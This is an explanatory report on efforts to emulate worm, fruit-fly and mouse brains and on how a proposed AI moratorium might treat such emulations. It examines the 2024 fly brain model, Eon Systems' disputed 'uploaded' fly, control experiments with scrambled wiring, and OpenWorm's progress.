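# Worm, Fly and Mouse Brain Emulations under an AI Moratorium

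## Animal brain emulation and the proposals to halt AI

Animal brain emulation is the effort to build a computer model that copies the workings of an animal's nervous system, neuron by neuron, closely enough to produce the animal's behaviour. The animals are mostly small laboratory species: the roundworm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly *Drosophila*, the larval zebrafish and, in the most ambitious current work, the mouse. Some researchers want a tool for neuroscience, while others see the animals as steps toward emulating a whole human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

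In 2026 a growing number of politicians and researchers called for a moratorium, a binding halt on developing more capable general AI. A brain emulation is software that can run on the same chips as AI, and a good enough one would behave intelligently. Anyone drafting a moratorium therefore has to decide whether it covers emulations.

### What an emulation contains

A brain emulation starts from a connectome, a map of every neuron in a nervous system and of the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Researchers make the map from dead tissue. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its errors. The finished map shows which cells connect, but little about the receptors, ion channels and transmitters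 that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a cell fires, so modellers must take those values from recordings of living animals or assume them.

To simulate a brain from its map, modellers represent each neuron with an equation. In a spiking model, each neuron sums its inputs and fires a discrete pulse when the total passes a threshold. Modellers can include or omit plasticity, the lasting change in connections between neurons that is the basis of learning. A model without plasticity can react to what it senses but cannot learn.

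Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, using Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 framework. A simulation matches the original's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a virtual fly can look right on a screen without reproducing what causes a real fly's behavior.

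Definitions of brain emulation differ. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists what a "minimal brain emulation" needs: nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, a diversity of cell types, neurons modelled at least as single points, and timing as fine as that of real spikes. A model can meet all of these requirements and still be inaccurate. The list also omits plasticity, so a model that cannot learn may qualify. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, the 2026 essay that accompanies the report, Schons argues for a stricter standard: any viable emulation must include changes in wiring that result from activity, along with some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones. By that standard, nobody has yet emulated any animal. The threshold for a "whole brain" also differs, at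 90% of the neurons in the full report and 95% in the web edition.

A brain model on its own produces only patterns of activity. An embodied emulation links the model to a simulated or physical body, so its output changes what it senses next. Eon Systems' virtual fly is one example.

The table shows how steeply the problem grows. The counts come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except the human synapse figure, which is a rough inference from Schons's numbers.

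| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 6,200 | whole nervous system, in about ten datasets |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million | whole female brain; whole male central nervous system |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per cubic millimetre | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | no settled count, probably hundreds of trillions | about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex |

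### Why animals come first

Computing power is not the main obstacle. According to Schons, consumer gaming hardware can already run simple model neurons for a whole fly. A mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 GPUs, the processors that also run AI, and a human brain about 20,000. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated about five minutes of biological time for 86 billion neurons, using 14,000 GPUs and running at 1/120 of real speed. But the team had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, and it gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. The simulation therefore tested the hardware but revealed little about how a human brain works.

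Modellers lack data, and they can get complete data only from small animals. Nobody has recorded every neuron of any animal at once. The best recordings capture about half the neurons of an immobilized worm and about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish. In mice, optical methods reach about a million neurons, a little over 1% of the total, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recording in mammals for the foreseeable future. Mapping dead tissue doesn't face these limits, because researchers can take as long as they need to image a fixed brain.

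Their plan follows from this difference. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies. They would also run perturbation experiments, in which they switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the others respond. They would use these data to learn how to predict what a neuron does from its structure, and would check the predictions in animals where they can measure what the neuron does. They would apply the method to mice and humans only after that, because for those species they may have complete wiring but only scattered recordings. Work on small animals should also show which biological details matter. Nobody knows yet whether a faithful model needs glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulators or a long list of molecular labels, and finding out is much cheaper in a fly than in a mouse.

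The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. For rodents, whose neurons are bigger and more branched, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that for a connectome to cost a billion dollars, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

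He expects a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, most likely a zebrafish larva or a fly, within three to eight years and for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He bases these guesses on trendlines and dozens of conversations with experts, and he calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. He also doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because so much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done. The first human emulation would be generic, assembled from many people's data, and would not preserve anyone's memories or personality.

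Sceptics point out that the worm still has no accurate emulation, forty years after its connectome was mapped. Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. This adequately explains the missing data, but nobody has shown for any animal that complete data would be enough to produce an accurate emulation.

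### The case for emulation during a halt

Many reasons for emulating brains have little to do with AI. With a faithful model, neuroscientists could study perception and memory under controlled conditions, and doctors could screen psychiatric and neurological treatments before testing them on living subjects. A moratorium broad enough to stop this work would prevent these benefits, which is itself an argument for an exemption.

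People who want a halt to AI often want one because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, behave as its makers intend. Some of them hope that a human emulation would have human values. Researchers might then be able to copy trusted people to create a workforce, enhance an emulated mind step by step, or just study its values. Schons came to the subject with such a hope but is now less certain of it, given the speed of AI development.

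A 2026 memo on emulation and AI safety finds these uses weak if AI development continues. Emulations would probably arrive after human-level AI. A single human emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, cost roughly $40,000 an hour, and think at most about five times as fast as a person. Ordinary AI could do almost any cognitive job for far less. A global moratorium would change the comparison by holding back the cheaper AI and leaving time to build emulations. Almost all the value the memo finds in early investment therefore comes from a scenario in which there is a coordinated moratorium and emulations are useful. It puts the chance of that scenario at about 1%.

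The memo also estimates the probability that early funding would make a difference. Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulations take *T* months to build, and early funding brings them forward by Δ months. The funding makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses between the new arrival date and the old one, which has a probability of roughly *h*Δe^(−*hT*). This probability peaks at Δ/(e*T*), when the expected life of the moratorium equals the building time (*h* = 1/*T*). If *T* is 12 months and $100 million saves 0.3 months, as the memo assumes, the probability is at most about 0.9%.

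The twelve-month figure assumes that the halt comes after very capable AI already exists and is doing much of the scientific work. If a halt began now, emulation would be left to human researchers, on something like Schons's schedule. A ten-year halt would be long enough to cover his estimate for a fish or a fly, and perhaps for a mouse, but not for a human. Anyone who hopes that human emulation will offer a safer route to advanced minds therefore needs a halt of two decades or more. Officials enforcing a shorter halt would be making decisions about emulations of worms, flies and mice.

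### Where a halt stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding moratorium on AI development appears to exist anywhere. There are calls for one, a bill in the US Congress, voluntary commitments and several detailed proposals.

The leading AI companies want to slow down without stopping. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he proposed five principles for a law, including independent evaluators inside AI companies and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. He still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has put off its next flagship model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic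 abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research at the company continues, UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Hours after Amodei's essay, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

Others want a halt. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. In October more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause in which manufacturers would stop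 producing chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is doing so, and Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

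Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much of that willingness. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September, is voluntary. Amodei credits it with advocating steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, but those steps fall short of a halt. The same month, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. According to the US Treasury Secretary, President Trump and President Xi have since agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from their talks contains the agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported in late November that Trump has also said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

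Opinion could still shift quickly. Holliday suggests that AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure might change what policymakers consider reasonable. A government that changed its mind could start from the full treaty text that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of catastrophe from superintelligence, published in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* condenses that text.

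Applying such a text to an emulated animal would raise three questions. Does a model animal that senses and acts in a simulated body count as an autonomous agent? Could someone repurpose it as a capable controller for other tasks? How much oversight does each stage of the work need, from a stored wiring map to a virtual mouse that learns?

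## Fly models and the source of their behaviour

The adult fruit fly's brain is the largest fully mapped so far, and in March 2026 a model of it seemed to make a simulated body walk, groom and eat. Whether such a simulated fly is an agent, and could be used for other tasks, depends on how much of its behaviour comes from the copied brain and how much from software written for the body. The brain model dates from 2024, and its makers tested it far more thoroughly than anyone has tested the embodied fly.

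### How the brain model works

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, describe a spiking model of 127,400 neurons, which they built from FlyWire, a public connectome of an adult female fly's brain. Every neuron follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule. It has a voltage that leaks back to a resting level of −52 millivolts when no input arrives. Spikes from other neurons push the voltage up or down. If it reaches −45 millivolts the neuron fires, its voltage drops back to −52, and input has no effect on it for the next 2.2 milliseconds. Two equations describe what happens between spikes:

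d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / τ

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V* is the resting level and *g* is the input still lingering from recent spikes. *T*, which is 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage moves, and τ, 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When a connected neuron fires, *g* jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by a weight *w*:

*w* = number of synapses × sign × 0.275 millivolts

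The connectome supplies the number of synapses between the two neurons. The sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. Electron microscope images don't show this directly, so the team used software that predicts each synapse's transmitter from the image. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if the software labelled more than half of its output sites as GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise.

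Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and about a quarter of the neurons use it. Making glutamate excitatory instead of inhibitory in the model stopped bitter taste from suppressing feeding and raised false alarms in one test from 1% to 16%. So the wiring map alone does not determine the model's behaviour. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation of this kind as "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state".

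The 0.275 millivolts is the only parameter the team tuned. They chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube (proboscis), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They took the other constants from earlier fly studies. With these values, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron needs the equivalent of roughly 160 synapses firing together to reach its threshold.

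A model with one adjustable number is hard to tune to produce a desired result, and making that number 30% smaller or larger lowered accuracy by only three to six points. But the number's value, 0.275 millivolts, was not measured in flies. *From perception to valence*, a later study of sweet taste, uses the same model and varies the number to make activity spread more or less widely. Shiu's team tuned the number on the sugar response and ran most of their tests on feeding, so their grooming tests are more independent evidence.

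### What the tests measured

For each experiment, Shiu and colleagues made chosen sensory neurons fire at random times with a set average rate, and recorded which other neurons responded over 30 one-second runs. They stimulated four kinds of taste neuron (sugar, water, bitter and a little-understood type, Ir94e) and 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. They then activated the strongest responders one at a time to see which could make MN9 fire, and silenced them one at a time to see which were necessary for it to fire.

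They checked the results against living flies, mostly with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could make MN9 fire. Real flies need five of the ten to extend the proboscis in response to sugar, and the model identified three of those.

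Some of the model's predictions were new. Earlier work suggested that Ir94e neurons attract flies to low salt, but in the model they suppressed feeding, though less completely than bitter neurons did. In living flies, switching on these neurons likewise reduced proboscis extension to weak sugar but did not stop the flies drinking strong sugar. In the grooming circuit, two groups of antennal neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The first group activated it strongly and the second did not, both in the model and in living flies, a difference that a simple synapse count would not have predicted.

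Most of the model's failures have identifiable causes. Its neurons fire only when excited, and inhibiting a neuron that isn't firing has no effect. The model therefore missed Phantom, a cell type that probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model omits.

The "95% accuracy" that the press repeated in 2026 also comes from this work. In a post that appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon Systems co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross claimed that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Futurism then applied the figure to the motor behaviour of a simulated fly, although the 2024 model had no body.

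The article by Shiu's team gives no such accuracy figure. The most likely source of the figure is a screen of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of them would make MN9 fire, and in living flies 10 of those 11 lifted the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect and was wrong about four of them. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%.

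The figure therefore measures only whether switching on one type of neuron produces one movement. Just 14 of the 106 types moved the rostrum at all, so a model that always predicted "no" would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 with a single false alarm. Shiu and colleagues report 91% accuracy across all 164 predictions they could check. Without the screen, accuracy falls to 84%.

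### How Eon gave the model a body

Shiu is now head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), announced "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The percentage matches the score of the 2024 model, which had no body. Eon has published no measurement of how closely the embodied fly behaves like a living one.

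Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the company's method. The body is NeuroMechFly, which other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 joints and runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes forces and contacts. Its second version, from 2024, already included simulated vision and smell, and software for walking.

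The brain model and the virtual body run in alternating steps of 15 milliseconds. Eon converts events in the virtual world into firing in matching sensory neurons, so contact with sugar drives the sugar-sensing taste neurons and "virtual dust" drives touch neurons in the antennae. After the brain model runs, Eon reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands for the body. The body's movement changes what the fly senses next. The company concedes that this exchange may be too slow for some behaviours.

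Eon had to make most of its choices at the readout. A fly's brain controls its legs and wings through descending neurons, which carry commands to the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* counts about 1,300 of them. Eon uses a handful whose roles earlier experiments had established: DNa01 and DNa02 for turning, oDN1 for forward speed and the antennal descending neurons for grooming. For feeding, it uses MN9. Eon also had to decide how sharply the fly should turn at a given firing rate, and it acknowledges choosing such mappings by hand, somewhat arbitrarily.

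The commands go to body controllers, software that turns instructions such as "walk" or "turn left" into joint movements. Eon took its walking controllers from NeuroMechFly with slight changes. They come from imitation learning, in which a program learns to reproduce the movements of real flies. The company compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, because one can use these to predict a lot about the car without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but the controllers, which correspond to the engine, do not copy any part of the animal.

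Eon's video also shows activity in the visual system, which Eon takes from a separate model of the fly's visual system and feeds into the brain model. The company calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour. The fly finds its food through invisible taste cues. It could not have fled from an approaching shadow, because although such stimuli activate escape neurons in the brain model, Eon had not yet implemented escape in the body.

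The company's own account also names several things that the fly lacks:

- It has no internal state. Hunger, arousal and readiness to mate all change how a real fly responds to the same taste, but the virtual fly is never hungry.
- It has no plasticity, so it forms no long-term memories.
- Hormones are largely missing, and so is neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how other neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues found the same gap in most brain models.
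- It has no nerve cord. In a real fly about 20,000 neurons there help to turn descending commands into movement, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back to the brain.
- Its neurons have no shape and no variety of ion channels, so the model omits any processing that happens within a single cell.

### The dispute over the "upload"

Press coverage mostly omitted this. Barrientos (2026) wrote in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body* that the fly walks and grooms "without AI training". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* described Eon as digitally copying real brains "rather than building AI", but noted that Eon had not released the code linking brain to body. Wissner-Gross had insisted that the fly was "not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology" (quoted in Clark, *The First whole-brain emulation*, 2026).

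These descriptions fit the central brain model, which nobody trained, but not the legs, which Eon trained to walk using machine learning. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, while Eon itself describes imitation learning.

Independent neuroscientists objected to the word "upload" and to the lack of evidence. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network might make the body walk if connected in the same way. He said that without details of how Eon built the fly, it was unclear whether the model was any more accurate than a random network. In an experiment that made a similar point, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm nervous system to a fly body through a trained network,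 and the body walked. Shiu conceded that the Eon fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Other reactions appear in TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, wanted Eon to compare the fly with real data on defined measures, and noted that the 91% remained unexplained. He added that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that the model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. His criticism is too harsh, since the model contains estimates of both, although nobody measured either directly.

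Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* answers that the 2024 brain model would then already have been a partial upload, as would any model that uses anatomical wiring. The essay also argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video, because walking and grooming are already built into the body.

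Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) adds that a pre-programmed body can hide a bad brain model, because the body turns even badly timed signals into plausible steps. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, would judge an emulation by comparing its internal activity with that of a living fly, whether or not the simulated fly reaches its food.

Turaga's doubt and the script objection lead to different conclusions. A random network might walk, but it would probably not start feeding on contact with sugar. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights in their model, sugar made MN9 fire in only 1 of 100 runs, compared with every run under the real weights. So the copied wiring probably makes the Eon fly eat at the right moment. But a one-line rule would produce the same behaviour, and a viewer couldn't tell from the video which was responsible.

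### Scrambled wiring and the nerve cord

To answer Turaga's question, researchers need a control experiment in which they scramble an embodied fly model's wiring and see whether the behaviour survives. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues reported such an experiment in October 2026 in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Their spiking model has 172,433 neurons and is built from a connectome of one female fly's brain and nerve cord. They kept the published parameters of the 2024 model and used no trained controller.

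Two fixed rules connect the model to a NeuroMechFly body. Odours and approaching objects set the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of leg motor neurons sets the gait. Turning also depends on DNa02 and on the output neurons of the mushroom body, the part of the brain where flies learn about smells.

Twenty simulated flies, each starting from different conditions, searched nine walled arenas for 32 odour sources. With the real wiring, they reached 95% of the sources, a figure unrelated to the 95% in the press. With scrambled wiring, which kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections, they reached 18%. When the team replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off, the score fell to 2%. Damaging the mushroom body cut the score to about 11%, partly because the second rule derives turning from the mushroom body's output.

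This is the best evidence so far that copied wiring can guide a simulated fly without any trained controller. But the stepping is less lifelike than it sounds, because the leg motor neurons' firing does not encode direction in this model and the rule always turns it into forward steps. The model therefore could not have walked backwards, even when the team activated the neurons that make real flies walk backwards.

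Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 known pathways outside the simulated body, using pass criteria written in advance. Seven passed. One failure involved the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the escape take-off. It fired in the model but could not activate the motor neuron it drives in a real fly. That connection is partly electrical, and the wiring map does not record electrical synapses. The pathway worked once the team added a substitute connection by hand. DNa02 passed because it raised the drive to the legs on its own side. But in the simulated body, extra drive on one side turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

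Even the sugar response weakened on the new map. Shiu's team had tuned their model's one free parameter so that sugar neurons firing at 100 spikes a second would drive MN9 strongly. With the same value in the new model, 100 spikes a second had no effect, and 200 produced fewer than two MN9 spikes a second. Adding a little random background activity pushed the response at 200 below the pass mark. So the parameter fitted for the 2024 model does not carry over well to another fly's wiring.

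The model's smell circuit also needed a correction. In living flies, 5% to 10% of the mushroom body's main cells respond to an odour, but 68% did so in the model, and they kept firing after the input stopped. The team fixed this by reducing the output of one class of neuron earlier in the smell pathway to 15% of its original value. They had also added a learning rule, in which dopamine weakens the mushroom body's output synapses, and the simulated fly came to avoid an odour it had previously approached. But the learning became specific to the odour only after they had made the reduction.

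The evidence from walking is more mixed. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg circuits of two male nerve cords and compared each with dozens of scrambled versions. They did not train any connections, but for each network, real or scrambled, they searched 132 combinations of three overall settings and kept the one that gave the best coordination. Many scrambled networks produced a rhythm at least as strong as the real ones did. In an earlier simulation study, Pugliese and colleagues had traced the walking rhythm to a circuit of three neurons. Guan's result suggests that many other circuits would also oscillate.

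The real wiring was better than scrambled wiring at making opposing muscles alternate, as they must for a leg to swing back and forth. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation and 0 is none, one real nerve cord scored 0.31 and its best scrambled version scored 0.15. The other real nerve cord scored 0.17 and its best scrambled version 0.08. When Guan and colleagues swapped inputs between opposing muscle groups while changing little else, the muscles contracted together instead. A rhythmic gait in a fly model is therefore weak evidence that its wiring is right, and the timing of opposing muscles is better evidence.

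Training can hide the difference between real and altered wiring. In a pilot experiment, *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) trained models of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. After training, networks with 70% of their connections moved held a heading over 40 time steps as well as networks with the real wiring. It is similarly unclear how much the wiring contributes to the behaviour of any trained controller with a connectome inside it, such as the one Jin, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026).

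The scrambling method also affects the comparison. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated foraging flies for 600 generations, some with a compressed fly connectome and some with randomised wiring. The real wiring had no detectable advantage on the main measure and was slightly behind at the final check. Park also found that two standard scrambling methods send over 10% of the smell system's output directly to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the real brain.

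Minnick's team used similar scrambling. Their scrambled flies may have failed partly because smell signals reached the legs by shortcuts that no real fly has. If so, a cruder copy of the brain might navigate fairly well as long as it kept smell and movement apart.

### Copied, fitted, hand-set and trained parts

The behaviour of an embodied fly model comes from four kinds of parts. Copied parts come from the anatomy of real animals. Fitted parts are numbers that researchers adjusted until the model matched a measurement. Hand-set parts are those a person chose directly. Trained parts are those a learning algorithm produced from data or rewards. The table sorts the parts of the two embodied flies into these four kinds.

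| Source | Eon Systems' fly | The fly of Minnick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | Wiring and synapse counts of the brain; shape of the body | Wiring and synapse counts of the brain and nerve cord; shape of the body |
| Fitted | Strength of a single synapse | The same strength, unchanged; in one version, also the output of one class of smell neuron |
| Hand-set | Identical neurons that are silent at rest; which events drive which sensory neurons; which output neurons to read, and how strongly each affects the body | The same neuron model; the two rules that connect it to the body |
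| Trained | Walking controllers; the visual model; the software that predicts transmitters | The software that predicts transmitters |

The sorting involves some judgement. For example, trained software predicted the signs of the connections in a real brain, so the signs are partly copied and partly trained. Most of the neurons' constants come from measurements or earlier models of flies, but using the same values for every neuron was a choice.

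A single behaviour usually draws on all four. When Eon's fly stops to clean its antennae, the signal starts with a hand-set link between virtual dust and touch neurons. It travels along copied wiring, at a fitted strength, to the antennal descending neurons. Eon's hand-set readout converts their firing into a command, and a trained controller moves the legs. The copied wiring helps determine when the fly grooms, but the controller produces the brushing motion that viewers recognise as a fly's.

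## Worm models and mouse models

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has only 302 neurons by the usual count and its wiring was mapped forty years ago. The mouse has far more neurons, and most of its wiring is unmapped. For both animals, modellers know too little about what the connections do, and they have filled the gap with assumptions, fitting or training. Their choice of method determines how much of the real animal each model captures.

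### What the worm's map leaves out

John White's team spent 15 years on the 1986 map. Their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, could not handle the job, so they traced neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. They pieced the map together from five worms, one of them a larva and one a male. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, later maps of single worms show that as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age, although mostly the same neurons touch each other. Nobody knows yet how much these differences matter for a simulation.

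Even a perfect map would not show what each connection does. Fly modellers could use software to guess every synapse's transmitter from the microscope images, but less was known about the circuit that makes a worm crawl. *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator* lists several properties of that circuit as largely unknown: which chemical synapses excite and which inhibit, how strong they are, how strong the gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) are, and how the motor neurons respond to input. The researchers therefore searched for settings that would make the circuit oscillate as it does in a crawling worm. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of numbers and keeps the versions that score best, and ran it from many random starting points to collect as many solutions as possible. Because different settings may work equally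 well, finding one gives a modeller little reason to think that the worm uses it.

The strengths of the worm's synapses are also poorly known. In *c302*, an article on software for modelling the worm's nervous system, the example circuit for crawling gives every connection the same weight, even where the wiring map shows several synapses between the same two neurons. A 2019 remapping by Cook and colleagues estimated strengths from the number of tissue slices each synapse spans. That measures a synapse's size, which is only a rough guide to its effect.

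Worms make more than 300 neuropeptides, which can carry signals between neurons that share no synapse. Biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. In 2023 Randi and colleagues published the most direct test of the wiring map so far. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, and many of the fast ones depended on the vesicles that release neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides.

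The worm's individual neurons are also poorly understood. Most of them probably do not spike but pass on graded voltages, so the fly models' threshold rule suits few of them. Researchers have to attach an electrode to a neuron to measure its electrical properties directly, and a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk puts the practical limit at about three neurons at a time.

Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that "a wiring diagram alone does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain". The failure to emulate the worm is weak evidence for this on its own, because few people have tried and they had little money. Randi's measurements are better evidence, because they show predictions from the wiring diagram failing in living worms.

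### OpenWorm

People have been trying to simulate the worm for more than 25 years. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head. They did not know the neurons' electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that would produce the reaction. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working on his own worm project at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012.

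OpenWorm, an open-source project by a scattered group of academics and volunteers, also started in 2011 and is still going. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's two main programs, c302 and Sibernetic. c302 generates the equations for neurons and muscles at a chosen level of detail, from simple integrate-and-fire cells to cells with many compartments and ion channels. Sibernetic simulates the body and the surrounding fluid as small particles that push against each other.

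A simulation runs in one direction, from neurons to muscles to body. c302 computes how the neurons' voltages change the muscles' voltages and how much calcium then builds up in each muscle. Sibernetic converts the calcium level into a contracting force and computes how the particles move, which bends the body. Other software can compare the simulated worm's outline with videos of real worms.

In the 2018 version, a person set the neurons' activity by hand at the start of this chain, so the result tested the muscles and body more than the wiring. The crawling circuit in *c302* comes closer to testing the wiring, but it uses only 39 neurons, and the modellers replaced some of the mapped connections with their own. Sarma and colleagues found that only a small minority of the worm's ion channels had been measured with electrodes, so the project has to model the rest on similar channels in other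 species.

The roadmap that OpenWorm (2026) published in February describes a working simulation with 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles and about 100,000 particles. The neurons use only four types of ion channel, which the modellers borrowed from recordings of muscle. Signals still pass only from the neurons to the body, so OpenWorm has not yet built an embodied emulation.

The roadmap also claims that the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency come within 15% of those of real worms. This is hard to assess because the standard run lasts 15 milliseconds of worm time, much too short to contain a crawling rhythm, and the software that makes videos runs out of memory after about two seconds. The project has shown longer runs, including a five-second one, but the roadmap itself lists the tool for checking movement against real worms as broken, so anyone who wants to confirm the 15%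 figure will first have to repair it.

OpenWorm plans to replace its model's identical neurons with 128 distinct classes by September 2026, then add touch, chemical gradients and 31,479 neuropeptide interactions by December 2026. The model would eventually cover all 959 cells of the adult body outside the germ line. Most of these tasks had no named leader when the roadmap came out.

Money is short as well. In *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*, executive director Stephen Larson (2026) announced in May the largest single gift in the foundation's history. White made the original map, and his gift will pay for updates to an online worm atlas and for students' travel to conferences. OpenWorm has also improved its tools for comparing connectomes and built a prototype that uses language models to check worm simulations. These are useful resources for other scientists, but Asterisk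 concluded that a lack of data had kept the project from making substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain.

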